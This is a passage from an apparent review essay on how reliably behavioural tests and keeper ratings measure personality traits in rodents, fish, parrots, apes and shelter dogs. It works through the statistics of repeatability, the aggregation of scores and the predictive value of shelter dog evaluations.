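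Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of repetition. In the mice, both kinds of score use only entries, so the summary measures differ from the single ones only in covering more trials, and they predicted better. In the isolation experiment, the single scores already combined time and entries, and repetition helped in the plus-maze but not in the light-dark box. Repetition therefore has some benefit of its own, but the comparison for rats overstates it.

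The choice of variables may also have made the scores look better than they would elsewhere. Varga and colleagues left out the delay before entering the exposed zone partly because scores that included it correlated less well between tests. For mice they kept only entries, for a similar reason. Choosing variables because they make the scores agree across tests will exaggerate that agreement somewhat, at least in the animals used for the choice. Another laboratory could get a fairer estimate by using the same method unchanged.

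Varga and colleagues accept that earlier visits alter behaviour in the plus-maze, but they give several reasons for repeating the test. Researchers object to a second trial mainly because benzodiazepines, a family of anti-anxiety drugs, no longer work in it. But researchers developed the maze to detect those drugs, and trait anxiety may involve much that the drugs don't affect. Some drugs and conditions have an effect only in an altered maze or after stress, not in the standard procedure. Repeated testing is hardly a problem in the light-dark box. Summary measures also predicted behaviour in the fourth week better than most single trials did, whether first, second or third, so the improvement can't come merely from including a later trial that resembled the fourth week more closely.

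This last argument shows that averaging adds information, but the animals already knew the apparatus by the fourth week. If the second, third and fourth visits all reflect how an animal behaves in a familiar place, an average of the earlier visits will predict the fourth very well but may still be a poor guide to how the animal reacts to something new. Testing that would require predicting behavior in a first encounter. The safe chamber in the fear experiment comes closest to such a test, and the predictions there were weaker.

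### How few trials are enough

An earlier version of the paper, *Improving anxiety research*, concluded that summary measures "are necessary" to capture trait anxiety in rodents, but the published figures support a weaker claim. A single trial generally gave about 80% of the best result that Varga and colleagues obtained with any number of trials when the aim was to predict behaviour in the same test under harsher conditions or to detect the effect of isolation. In the plus-maze, however, one trial did not detect the isolation effect. Two trials in the light-dark box reached 96% of the maximum. Predicting behaviour in a different test or a new place usually took at least two trials, and the number of genes found was still rising at the third trial.

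They advise running the light-dark box three times, with a day between trials, and scoring both time and entries. This takes little extra work and suits a laboratory that wants a steadier measure without learning a new procedure. But they based the advice on trials a week apart. Trials closer together are more likely to be affected by the same infection or the same disturbance in the animal room, so averaging three of them may give a less reliable measure than averaging three weekly ones.

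The advice also limits the experimenter to one kind of apparatus. Varga and colleagues suggest adding the plus-maze for a fuller picture, and their isolation experiment allows a rough comparison between repeating one test and using both. With two trials per rat, the groups differed by 0.96 standard deviations if both trials were in the light-dark box, 0.64 if both were in the plus-maze, and 0.90 with one trial in each. Using both tests therefore produced nearly as large an effect as repeating the better one, without requiring the experimenter to know which was better, whereas repeating the plus-maze would have lost a third of the effect.

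A combined score also has a statistical advantage. *Unified Behavioral Scoring for Preclinical Models* describes an experiment in which the elevated zero maze, the light-dark box and a measurement of stress hormone in droppings gave different results for the same mice. Testing each result separately raises the chance that one will look significant by accident. Merging them with equal weights leaves a single comparison, but the researchers then have to justify treating three conflicting measures as measures of the same thing.

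## Whether different tests measure the same trait

Averaging different tests into one score makes sense only if the tests have a cause in common. Calling the average "fearfulness" assumes that one lasting tendency raises or lowers an animal's score in every test. If it does, scores on the tests should correlate positively across animals. Suppose animals' long-run average scores in each of two tests correlate at 0.7 with their fearfulness, and the tests have nothing else in common. The two averages then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

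In single trials with a repeatability of 0.37, noise would shrink that correlation to about 0.18. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable each test is before they can say whether two tests agree.

### Two kinds of persistence

Two measures from an experiment on great apes show what happens when tests share no cause. In *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008) tried to measure how persistent each ape was. In one test, the ape faced a box with 20 yellow buttons. Pressing a button had released food in training but no longer did, and the experimenter timed how long the ape pressed over five minutes. The other measure was how often observers saw the ape busy with one of the enrichment boxes in its enclosure.

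Both measures were stable. Scores from one two-week period correlated with those from a second, about a month later, at 0.76 for the buttons and 0.80 for the enrichment box. But the two measures correlated with each other at −0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 16 apes.

If the button and enrichment-box scores are unrelated, putting them on a common scale and averaging them gives similar middling scores to an ape that presses buttons for much longer than most but ignores the box, an ape that does the reverse, and an ape that is ordinary at both. The average correlates with each measure at 1/√2, or 0.71. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gives a 75% chance of identifying which of two apes will press the buttons longer, so the button score alone is a better measure of button pressing. The average does not help predict performance on a third task that has nothing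 in common with either.

The combined score was as stable as its parts, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two periods, so its stability was no sign that the two measures were unrelated. Averaging two unrelated measures leaves stability roughly unchanged. If the measures had correlated at 0.49, like the two fear tests in the example, averaging them would have raised stability to about 0.85.

Adding up unrelated scores can be useful. A shelter manager might count a dog's separate problems to estimate how much work the dog will be for a family. The total only summarizes the problems counted, so the manager shouldn't expect it to predict how the dog will behave in other situations.

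### Tests of boldness in fish and birds

Boldness is among the most studied traits in animals. Most researchers use the word to mean something like a willingness to take risks, but they disagree about whether it includes reactions to new things. Carter and colleagues point out in their review of methods that one influential definition excludes these reactions. In *A Methodological Review of Personality-Related Studies in Fish*, Toms, Echevarria and Jouandot (2010) found that experimenters measured boldness by the response to a new object, a new place or danger. If boldness is one tendency, the results of these tests should agree.

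*On the validity of a single boldness assay in personality research*, a 2013 paper by Christa Beckmann and Peter Biro, shows that even tests that look alike can give different results. In Ward's damselfish and the Ambon damselfish, scores on an emergence test didn't match the fish's behaviour in their home tanks. The emergence test and one of the home-tank measures both timed a fish leaving cover, yet the two were unrelated.

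The obvious difference between the tests is novelty. A fish could be slow to enter a strange place but quick to resume normal activity at home. Familiarity can also change what a test measures during an experiment. Edwards et al. (2013) raised this problem with earlier work in which Biro tested Ward's damselfish twice a day for a week. The surroundings grew more familiar over the week, so Edwards et al. believed the activity score mixed exploration of a new place with ordinary activity.

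Beckmann and Biro concluded that researchers should question using any single test to measure personality. That seems right, but their results don't show which of the tests measures boldness, or whether these fish have a general trait of boldness.

Tests agree much better in male two-spotted gobies. *Context Consistency and Seasonal Variation in Boldness of Male Two-Spotted Gobies* reports strong correlations among four measures: the standard emergence and open-field tests, how long it took to catch the fish, and how long the fish stayed motionless after a disturbance. This is good evidence that some lasting trait links the four, though it could partly be activity, since a sluggish fish will emerge slowly, explore little and stay still longer.

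In a 2008 experiment on guppies by Burns, which Carter and colleagues describe, the open-field and emergence tests correlated with each other, but neither correlated with a novel-object test. Burns concluded that researchers should not use the novel-object test to measure boldness in guppies. The agreement between the other two tests is weak evidence for that conclusion, because both score how a fish moves through an unfamiliar space. Carter and colleagues warn that tests can correlate merely because they use similar methods, which psychologists call shared method variance.

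Kerman, Sieving and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of boldness assays and associated behavioral measures in a social parrot*, took seven measures from three tests on 33 captive monk parakeets. They put a small plush toy in each bird's food bowl. The birds took about twelve minutes on average to start feeding, whereas on ordinary days they had taken about a minute. At least two weeks later, they timed how long each bird took to leave a small box for an unfamiliar cage. Twenty minutes after the bird came out, they uncovered a model owl and counted the bird's calls and flights for a minute.

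Kerman and colleagues found three underlying dimensions in the seven measures from the three tests. If all the tests measured boldness equally well, one dimension should have accounted for all seven measures. They interpreted one dimension, which combined measures from the emergence and owl tests, as boldness, and the other two as aspects of feeding. No single measure explained as much as 55% of the variation in the boldness dimension or identified more than half of the birds at its extremes.

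The design could have produced much of this pattern. The emergence and owl tests took place in the same cage on the same morning, so a bird that was unwell or agitated that day would have behaved unusually in both. The novel-object test took place on a different day in a different cage. It also supplied four of the seven measures, all about feeding, so feeding dimensions were likely to appear. Running the emergence and owl tests on separate days would have shown whether the link between them was lasting.

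When two tests disagree, their results alone can't show whether the trait depends on the context or one of the tests fails to measure it. In a 1998 experiment on pumpkinseed sunfish, Coleman and Wilson found that the fish's reactions to a threatening object and to new food were unrelated. They concluded that boldness depends on the context, so that a fish can be bold towards predators but shy of new food. Toms and colleagues reply that one of the measures may not reflect boldness. A researcher who adds a second test with predators and a second with new food can see whether the tests agree within each pair. If they do, the fish have two separate tendencies, but if one test agrees with none of the others, that test is probably at fault.

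### Fourteen tests on great apes

Uher and colleagues applied a much larger battery to 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Sixteen of the apes took 14 tests, and observers watched all 20 in their social groups in two further situations. In one test, a stranger in a rubber mask, a wig and yellow boots silently offered the ape grapes. In another, a loudspeaker suddenly played half a minute of French news. The experimenters gave most tests two or three times within about 15 days, waited two weeks, and then repeated everything.

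They scored 76 behaviours and averaged each over the sessions within a period. These averages correlated at 0.78 between the two periods, which is high for animal behaviour, probably in part because each average covered several sessions. They then combined the behaviours into 19 traits, such as curiosity and aggressiveness. The traits correlated at 0.77 between periods, so combining behaviours did not improve stability on average.

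We would expect this if the combined behaviours had little in common, as with the two measures of persistence. The comparison is rough, because some traits consisted of only one behaviour and two traits had very low stability. But the correlations between situations support the same reading. For eight traits, Uher and colleagues compared each ape's scores in different situations and checked how stable its pattern of scores across those situations was from the first period to the second.

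| Trait | Correlation between situations | Stability of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness to humans | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Anxiousness | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Arousability | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Physical activity | −0.14 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | −0.30 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Noise can't explain the low average in the first column, because correcting for the instability of the scores raises it only to about 0.25 or 0.3. That is close to the figure from Mischel and Peake's data on conscientious behaviour in students. Relative to the other apes, some were more aggressive to their keepers than to the masked stranger and others were less so, and these differences persisted into the second period.

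Friendliness to humans is the clear exception. An ape that sat close to its keeper also tended to sit close to the experimenter and to the masked stranger, so its average score across those three situations should help predict how it will behave with a fourth person. For a trait with the average correlation of 0.19, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of only 0.48 for four situations, and about 17 situations are needed to reach 0.80. Even these figures hold only if the new situations resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other.

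Different signs of the same trait could also be unrelated within one situation. While an experimenter slowly cut up fruit in front of the ape, observers recorded seven signs of arousal, including rocking, pacing, scratching and grinning. The average correlation among them was −0.06. Uher and colleagues argue that individuals express arousal in different ways, so a researcher who records only scratching will misjudge an ape that rocks. If so, it would be right to average all seven signs even though they don't correlate. Alternatively, there may be no general arousability to measure. We can't distinguish these views from the correlations alone, but we could with a measure from outside the test, such as heart rate. If heart rate rises both in apes that rock and in apes that scratch, the two behaviors probably express the same state.

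With 16 to 20 apes, any one of these correlations is very uncertain. A correlation of 0.25 from 16 animals is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.7. Mixing four species may also have raised some of the correlations, because a lasting difference between species, such as gorillas and bonobos, counts as a difference between individuals. The low average across many comparisons is more trustworthy than the correlation for any single trait.

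### Ratings by people who know the animals

A keeper who has looked after an ape for years has seen it meet strangers, lose fights, find new objects and wait for food. When the keeper rates the ape as curious, the rating is an informal average over those episodes. It covers far more occasions and situations than any test battery, though the keeper follows no rule in choosing or weighting the episodes.

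Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, asked ten keepers to rate the same 20 apes on two questionnaires, with four or five keepers rating each ape. One questionnaire used statements about behaviour, such as that the ape often touches new objects for a long time, and the other used single adjectives, such as "curious". A single keeper's rating on a behaviour statement had an average reliability of 0.37, which happens to be the average repeatability Bell and colleagues found for a single behavioural measurement. Averaging the keepers' ratings raised the reliability to 0.72.

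Across 17 traits, the behaviour statements correlated with measured behaviour at 0.56 on average and the adjectives at 0.35. This is partly because many of the statements Uher and Asendorpf wrote described the very behaviours that the tests measured. But some adjectives were also poor guides to behaviour. "Friendly" towards other apes was unrelated to how much an ape groomed others or sat in contact with them. "Excitable" was unrelated to arousal before meals, but had a correlation of 0.42 with arousal in strange situations. The keepers apparently used the word only for the second kind of arousal, while the researchers had grouped the two together. The apes' behaviour also gives little reason to group them, since arousal in one situation barely predicted arousal in another.

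Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating animal personalities*, compared ratings of boldness with a single experimental test in 58 wild chacma baboons from two groups in Namibia. Observers who had followed the animals for at least three months rated their boldness on a five-point scale. Between four and seven people rated each baboon, and the reliability of their combined ratings was 0.80. For the test, the researchers put an unfamiliar food, such as a dyed egg or a small bread roll, in each baboon's path when no others were near, and filmed what it did. None of the raters had watched these experiments.

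The five measures from the films formed two unrelated dimensions. One mainly reflected how long a baboon inspected and handled the food, and the other how quickly it approached and first touched it. The observers' boldness ratings correlated at 0.56 with the first and had no detectable relationship with the second. Novel-object tests are usually scored by how soon the animal approaches, which in these baboons would not have measured what the observers meant by boldness.

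A correlation of 0.56 is about the highest one could expect with one trial per animal. If the experiment had a repeatability of 0.37, noise would have limited the correlation to √(0.80 × 0.37), or 0.54, even if the ratings and the experiment measured the same trait. So the experiment was probably more repeatable than that, or chance raised the correlation slightly. Some of the correlation may come from age, since the animals ranged from juveniles to adults, but the relationship remained when Carter and colleagues controlled for age.

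Ratings don't always agree with experiments so well. Carter and colleagues list earlier comparisons in zoos. Among 53 black rhinoceroses, 12 of 48 correlations between rated items and test responses were significant, and among 44 cheetahs, 22 of 75 were. Both counts are several times what chance would produce, but most pairs showed no clear relationship.

### Whether raters only share a stereotype

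Keepers could agree in their ratings without knowing much about the individual animals. They talk to each other and may share assumptions, such as that big males are aggressive or that curious apes are also playful. Averaging the keepers' ratings would not remove these assumptions, and the agreement would then reflect the keepers' shared beliefs rather than the animals' temperaments.

The best reply to the objection that raters rely on stereotypes is that their ratings predict behaviour they didn't see. Ratings of baboons had a correlation of 0.56 with a food experiment, which could come from a partly true stereotype but not from a false one. If young males really are bolder, someone who rated every baboon by age and sex alone would predict some of the results. But the link between ratings and experiment held up when Carter and colleagues allowed for age, and they found no significant effect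 of sex on it. The ratings therefore evidently contained information about individuals beyond their age class.

As a second reply, Uher and Asendorpf point out that their keepers agreed more about traits they had more opportunity to observe. In the first round, agreement and opportunity correlated at 0.63 for the adjectives and 0.67 for the behaviour statements. Uher and Asendorpf argue that opportunity shouldn't matter if gossip or shared theories produced the agreement. This evidence is weaker, because keepers probably also talk most about the behaviour they see most often.

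Neither reply rules out bias in particular ratings. A keeper who likes an ape may rate it too high on every pleasant trait, making those traits seem more closely related than they are. Uher later became more critical of questionnaires, and Uher and Visalberghi (2016), in *Observations versus assessments of personality*, compared five methods in capuchin monkeys and suggested that problems with such ratings explain why findings based on them often fail to replicate. Ratings are therefore most useful as a check on tests, since the two probably have different errors. An ape's sluggish morning can spoil a trial without affecting its keeper's opinion, and the keeper's affection doesn't change how long the ape handles an object.

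### Checks to make before combining scores

Before comparing tests, researchers need to know whether each one gives consistent results when repeated. Budaev (1997), in *"Personality" in the Guppy (Poecilia reticulata)*, checked this before combining any measures. He tested 29 male guppies in an open arena, in a tank with a larger fish behind glass, in a tank with other guppies behind glass, and in front of a mirror. Each fish took each test two or three times, which yielded up to 83 measures per fish. Most measures were repeatable, but skittering, a series of rapid darts, was not, so Budaev dropped it.

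Time spent inspecting the larger fish also had a low overall reliability, 0.24 across three trials. The first trial was unrelated to the second and third, but those two correlated with each other at 0.87. Budaev suggests that on the first visit a guppy is finding out about an unknown predator, and that on later visits it is keeping watch on a familiar one. If he had relied on the overall figure, he would have discarded a measure that was very consistent from the second trial onwards. He used each fish's highest score instead of an average, a choice he made after seeing the data and that would need testing on other fish.

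The next step is to check whether the tests correlate after correction for attenuation, which divides the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two tests' repeatabilities. If two tests correlate at 0.20 and each has a repeatability of 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.50, and more trials of each should reveal a substantial relationship. With repeatabilities of 0.80, the corrected correlation is only 0.25, and the tests mostly measure different things.

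The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 30 animals, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.52. Dividing by 0.40 widens that to between −0.43 and 1.30, a range that includes both no correlation and a perfect one. A small experiment with noisy tests therefore can't show whether two tests measure the same trait. Answering that takes more trials on more animals. The tests should also take place on different days, because an animal's temporary state may otherwise make the results correlate. Varga and colleagues found that three anxiety tests in rats and mice correlated consistently only after results were averaged over several weeks.

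With three or more tests, factor analysis can estimate how strongly each one reflects a shared cause. Suppose the corrected correlations are 0.48 between tests A and B, 0.40 between A and C, and 0.30 between B and C. If a single cause produces all three, each correlation is the product of two loadings, a loading being the correlation between a test and the cause. Multiplying the two correlations that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's loading:

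0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

So A has a loading of 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. Two tests provide only one correlation, which isn't enough to work out two loadings. Three tests provide just enough correlations to work out the loadings, but not enough to also test the assumption of a single cause. Four tests make that possible, because they provide six correlations and have only four loadings. If no set of loadings reproduces all six correlations reasonably well, more than one cause is needed to explain them.

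Budaev used a related method, principal component analysis, on ten measures from the arena and the tank with the larger fish. He found two main dimensions, which he called exploration and fear avoidance. The second separated fish that tried to escape from fish that froze. The number of squares a guppy crossed in the open arena had a loading of 0.56 on exploration and 0.60 on fear avoidance, so each dimension accounted for about a third of the variation in this standard measure. The score alone could not show whether a guppy that crossed many squares was exploring the arena or looking for a way out.

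Ten measures are a lot for 29 fish. Budaev cites a traditional rule of ten animals per measure but argues that three are enough when the scores are reliable averages. Even with enough animals, the method finds only dimensions that the chosen measures reflect, and the researcher has to name them. If Budaev had left out escape attempts, he might have found one dimension and called it boldness. Toms and colleagues advise using several measures of each trait and treating the names with caution.

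The last check is whether the combined score predicts something outside the battery that the trait should influence. To test this, White, Meekan and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Measures of Boldness and Their Relationships to Survival*, released young lemon damselfish onto patches of natural habitat, took 12 measures of boldness from four tests, and compared them with how well the fish survived. Researchers should choose the combined score before making such a comparison, because even if 12 independent measures have nothing to do with survival, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to predict it at the usual 5% level.

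A score should also fail to predict what the trait doesn't influence, and a control condition is an easy way to test this. Carter and colleagues' review of methods describes a stickleback experiment by Dingemanse and others that was meant to measure boldness towards a predator in the next compartment. The fish behaved much the same when the compartment was empty, so the experimenters stopped calling the behaviour boldness and described it as exploration of an altered environment.

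## Predicting how shelter dogs behave after adoption

Shelters test dogs to predict how they will behave in a home, but they can only test them in the shelter. *Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?* (Clay, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) describes the tests used at a Queensland shelter run by Australia's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA). Five days after a dog arrives, two staff members put it through 11 tests in about 15 minutes. Like the evaluation at the New York shelter, the tests include handling, play, an artificial hand that interferes with the dog's food, a stranger and another dog. They also include an unfamiliar room to explore, a sudden fright, a person who runs and then freezes, a toddler-sized doll, a fake cat and two minutes alone.

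This battery samples many different situations in a single session, so a stomach ache that morning can affect all 11 scores. The shelter is a longer-lasting source of error. Clay and colleagues list isolation, noise, poor sleep and the loss of familiar routines among its stresses. Some dogs react by becoming aggressive and others by going quiet, and one study they cite found more aggression two weeks after admission than in the first day or two. Repeating the evaluation on ten different days would average out the effect of the stomach ache, but not the effects of the shelter, because the dog would be there every time.

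### What one evaluation predicts

In *Development of the behavioural assessment for re-homing K9's (B.A.R.K.) protocol*, Mornement, Coleman and colleagues (2014) designed 12 subtests to imitate everyday situations and tried them in a working shelter. Fear was the most reliable trait, with scores for the same dogs correlating at 0.95 between raters and 0.82 between a first and second evaluation. For the protocol as a whole, agreement was moderate to strong between raters but relatively weak between the two evaluations.

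They then followed 67 dogs that had passed and been adopted. Fear in the shelter correlated at 0.42 with fear after adoption, and friendliness in the shelter correlated at 0.49 with friendliness after adoption. Nothing else they measured predicted later behavior. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 means that the friendlier of two dogs in the shelter has a 66% chance of being the friendlier one after adoption.

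If the shelter's fear scores had been perfectly repeatable, their correlation with behaviour at home would have risen only from 0.42 to 0.46 (0.42 / √0.82, where 0.82 is the scores' repeatability). Most of the gap between 0.42 and a perfect correlation must come from differences between the shelter and the home, or from errors in what adopters reported.

The tests predicted aggression less well. In *Evaluation of the Predictive Validity of the Behavioural Assessment for Re-Homing K9's*, Mornement, Coleman and colleagues (2015) surveyed the adopters of 74 dogs two to eight months after adoption. Almost a quarter said their dog had growled at, snapped at or tried to bite a person, and the assessment had not predicted which dogs would. Clay and colleagues likewise found that the Queensland tests predicted friendly, fearful and anxious behaviour but not aggression or food guarding, though only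 about one adopter in eight took part in their survey.

Neither shelter could fairly test predictions of aggression, because the dogs that looked most aggressive didn't go to new homes. Leaving out one end of the range usually lowers a correlation, and nobody knows how the missing dogs would have behaved in a family.

A longer battery doesn't necessarily predict behaviour better. Poulsen, Lisle and Phillips (2010), in *An Evaluation of a Behaviour Assessment to Determine the Suitability of Shelter*, examined a battery of 28 tests. About 80 days after adoption, a different assessor repeated the tests on 39 of the dogs. The two sets of scores correlated only for tests in which the assessor had no direct contact with the dog.

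The B.A.R.K. correlations are about as high as research on dogs in general would suggest. Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues (2013), in *Personality Consistency in Dogs*, combined 822 estimates from 31 studies that measured the same dogs at least twice, and found an average correlation of 0.43. Dogs were more consistent when they were older, when less time had passed between measurements, and when researchers used exactly the same test both times. That last condition is never met when a shelter predicts how a dog will behave in a home.

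Fratkin and colleagues also expected scores that combined several behaviours to be more consistent than single measures, but found no difference. This is some evidence against a simple version of the aggregation principle, but it isn't strong, because they compared different studies, which also differed in their dogs, traits and intervals. They also counted any sum or average of several behaviours as an aggregate, even if all the behaviours came from one session and shared that day's errors.

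### From a score to a decision about one dog

Because a correlation describes a group of dogs and a shelter has to decide about one dog at a time, Patronek and Bradley (2016) treat an evaluation as a medical test that comes out positive when a dog growls, snaps or bites. Patronek is a paid consultant to the National Canine Research Council, and Bradley is one of its employees. The Council's website presents their paper, *No better than flipping a coin*, as a strong case for ending formal evaluations. Readers can check the arithmetic, so the affiliation matters mainly for the choice of inputs and the wording of the conclusions.

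The calculation uses four quantities:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of dogs with problem behaviour at home that test positive in the shelter.
- **Specificity** is the share of dogs without such behaviour that test negative.
- The **base rate** is the share of all tested dogs that will show the behaviour at home.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of dogs testing positive that will show it.

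People easily confuse the first with the last. A test can catch nearly every problem dog and still be wrong about most of the dogs it flags, because there are so many harmless dogs to flag by mistake. The formula is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Patronek and Bradley set the base rate at 16%. In a telephone survey of people who had given up a pet, 46% blamed a problem with the animal, and 35% of those with dogs to rehome for such a problem named aggression, which makes 16% overall. Three other sources gave 11% to 15%. They had no accepted figures for the accuracy of shelter evaluations, so they borrowed two pairs from a review of tools for predicting violence and crime in people, and made up a third pair that they considered wildly optimistic. For 1,000 dogs, 160 of which will cause trouble, the results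 are:

| Source of the figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human violence | 92% | 36% | 147 | 538 | 21.5% |
| Predicting human crime | 41% | 80% | 66 | 168 | 28.1% |
| Optimistic guess | 85% | 85% | 136 | 126 | 51.9% |

Even with the optimistic figures, nearly half of the dogs that fail would have been harmless at home, which is what Patronek and Bradley mean by a coin flip.

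Comparing the optimistic test to a coin toss makes it look worse than it is. If the shelter flagged dogs by tossing a coin, it would flag about 80 of the 160 problem dogs and 420 of the 840 others, so only 16% of the flagged dogs would cause trouble. The optimistic test more than triples that figure. It provides a good deal of information, but not enough to justify killing a dog. The test with the accuracy of the violence tools barely improves on a coin toss.

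Passing the test is also less reassuring than Patronek and Bradley suggest. A negative result is right 88% of the time in the second case, although they write that it is right more than 90% of the time in all three. Picking a dog without any test would give a harmless one 84% of the time.

How often the test is right about the dogs it flags depends heavily on the base rate chosen. Patronek and Bradley estimate that about 9% of American dogs bite someone in a year, and about 1.3% inflict a bite that someone sees a doctor about. At 1.3%, the optimistic test would be right about only 7% of the dogs it flags. If growling counts, the base rate is higher than 16%. Mornement and colleagues' adopters reported 25%, and at that rate the same test would be right for about 65% of the dogs it flags. But growling is common in pet dogs, and few people would put a dog down for it. More serious behaviour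 is rarer and harder to predict.

How a shelter combines its tests also affects how many false alarms it gets. Some shelters fail a dog for a single growl in any subtest. If each of nine subtests wrongly flags 5% of harmless dogs, and the errors are unrelated, only 63% of harmless dogs (0.95⁹) will pass. Requiring a bad reaction in at least two subtests would raise the pass rate to 93%, though the shelter would miss more problem dogs. Scoring a dog on its worst reaction gives none of the benefit of averaging, and each extra subtest gives a harmless dog another chance to fail.

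### What happened to dogs that failed

Some shelters do place dogs that guard their food, so the calculation can be checked. In *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles to Predict*, McGuire, Orantes and colleagues (2020) surveyed the adopters of 139 dogs from the New York shelter with the nine-test evaluation. They asked what the dog did when a family member took away a toy, bone or other valued object.

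| | Growled, snarled, snapped or bit at home | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded in the shelter | 9 | 10 |
| Did not guard in the shelter | 13 | 104 |

Of the 136 dogs, 22 (16%) guarded at home, the same base rate that Patronek and Bradley had assumed. Specificity was 91%, better than in their optimistic case, but sensitivity was only 41%. Of the dogs that had guarded in the shelter, 47% did so at home, compared with 11% of the others. The evaluation was informative, but it was wrong about slightly more than half of the dogs it flagged. It also missed three of the four worst cases, dogs that snapped or bit when someone took an object away.

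Guarding after adoption also depended on the situation. Among dogs that had guarded in the shelter, 33% did so at home when someone took their food, 10% when someone approached them while they ate, and 5% when someone approached their favourite sleeping place. Some of these figures may be low because staff had warned the adopters and given them training advice. But most adopters didn't consider their dog possessive, whatever the shelter had found.

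### Why a more reliable test would not be enough

A shelter might hope to solve the problem by evaluating each dog several times. In an invented example, one evaluation has a reliability of 0.40, and a dog's lasting tendency to be aggressive in the shelter correlates at 0.50 with its aggression at home. The shelter flags as many dogs as it expects to cause trouble, choosing those with the highest average scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, and errors on different days are unrelated, repetition has this effect:

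| Evaluations averaged | Reliability | Correlation with behaviour at home | Flagged dogs that cause trouble, base rate 16% | Flagged dogs that cause trouble, base rate 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 30% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 40% | 14% |

Evaluating a dog ten times is better than evaluating it once, but most of the flagged dogs would still be harmless, and even unlimited further evaluations would add almost nothing. Repeated evaluations make the shelter more certain of how a dog behaves in the shelter, but the remaining errors come from dogs that behave differently at home. When few dogs cause trouble, wrongly flagging even a modest share of the others means that more harmless dogs are flagged than troublesome ones.

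Evidence from a different setting can help more. If the optimistic test flags a dog and a second, equally accurate source, such as a foster carer, reports the same problem, the chance that the dog will cause trouble rises from 52% to 86%. However, requiring both reports would catch only 72% of the problem dogs. Both figures are correct only if the two sources make unrelated mistakes. A second evaluation in the same shelter would not meet that condition, because a dog that snaps out of fear of the place could fail both times.

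### What it would take to validate an evaluation

In 2019, Patronek and Bradley reviewed 17 published studies with Elizabeth Arps, another Council employee. The National Canine Research Council's summary of their review, *What is the evidence for reliability and validity of behavior evaluations for shelter dogs?*, gives their standard for calling a test validated. Different raters must agree, a dog must score similarly when retested, results must hold up in different shelters, and the test must measure what it claims to measure. Researchers must show all this repeatedly, with enough shelter dogs and under realistic conditions.

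No evaluation met the standard. Five studies reported agreement between raters, and it was acceptable in three. Six examined whether results were consistent on retesting, with some success in two, and none compared shelters. Six tried to show that scores predict behaviour at another time, but the correlations were weak to moderate, the samples were biased, or the subtests that worked, such as those on play, had little practical importance.

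The reviewers also warn that high agreement figures can mislead. In one study, the evaluation and the dog's behaviour at home agreed on biting for 81.8% of dogs. Most dogs don't bite in either place, so much of that agreement was due to chance, and agreement corrected for chance was only 42%. The reviewers used the published sensitivities and specificities to estimate that 64% of positive results in typical shelters would be false.

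A test can fail this demanding standard and still carry some information. In three of the studies, dogs that people already considered aggressive scored differently from other dogs. The reviewers called for a moratorium on using an evaluation as the only basis for deciding a dog's fate, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *In Short* (2019).

### Watching a dog for longer

Many critics of single evaluations would prefer shelters to observe dogs throughout their stay. In *Modelling personality, plasticity and predictability in shelter dogs*, Goold and Newberry analysed how dogs behaved with unfamiliar people during their first month in a shelter. Differences between dogs were more repeatable a week after arrival than on the first day, which suggests that a very early evaluation partly records how a dog reacts to being admitted.

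*Predicting individual shelter dog behaviour after adoption using longitudinal behavioural assessment* gives the most direct evidence on whether long observation predicts behaviour at home. It compares more than 28,000 shelter records on 241 dogs with telephone reports from their adopters, across eight kinds of situation. Behaviour in the shelter correlated at 0.38 (plausible range 0.20 to 0.55) with behaviour in the same kind of situation after adoption.

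That correlation of 0.38 is no higher than the B.A.R.K. correlations for fear and friendliness, even though each dog had more than a hundred records on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 0.38 covers all eight situations, while 0.42 and 0.49 are the best results from a protocol that mostly failed to predict. But the statistical model allowed for measurement error, so noise probably doesn't explain the modest figure. The researchers consider their predictions reasonably accurate, partly because the model also estimates how uncertain each one is, so a shelter can look for more evidence before acting on an uncertain prediction.

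Previous owners' reports are also an imperfect guide to how a dog behaves in a new home. McGuire and colleagues had such reports for 44 of their dogs. Of the 13 dogs whose previous owners had described guarding, five (38%) guarded objects in the new home. These owners had usually seen far more of the dog than an evaluator does in one session, but their reports agreed with the adopters' slightly less well than the evaluation did. With so few dogs, the difference could be due to chance.

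Daily notes by staff have their own bias. The ASPCA, a large American animal welfare charity, warns in its *Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments* that staff and volunteers often hesitate to report problems because they don't want to get a dog into trouble. If they all do this, averaging their notes will not correct the bias. The ASPCA thinks a stay in a foster home may give the most accurate picture, which is plausible because it removes the dog from the shelter. But it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether any one source predicts behaviour at home better than the others.

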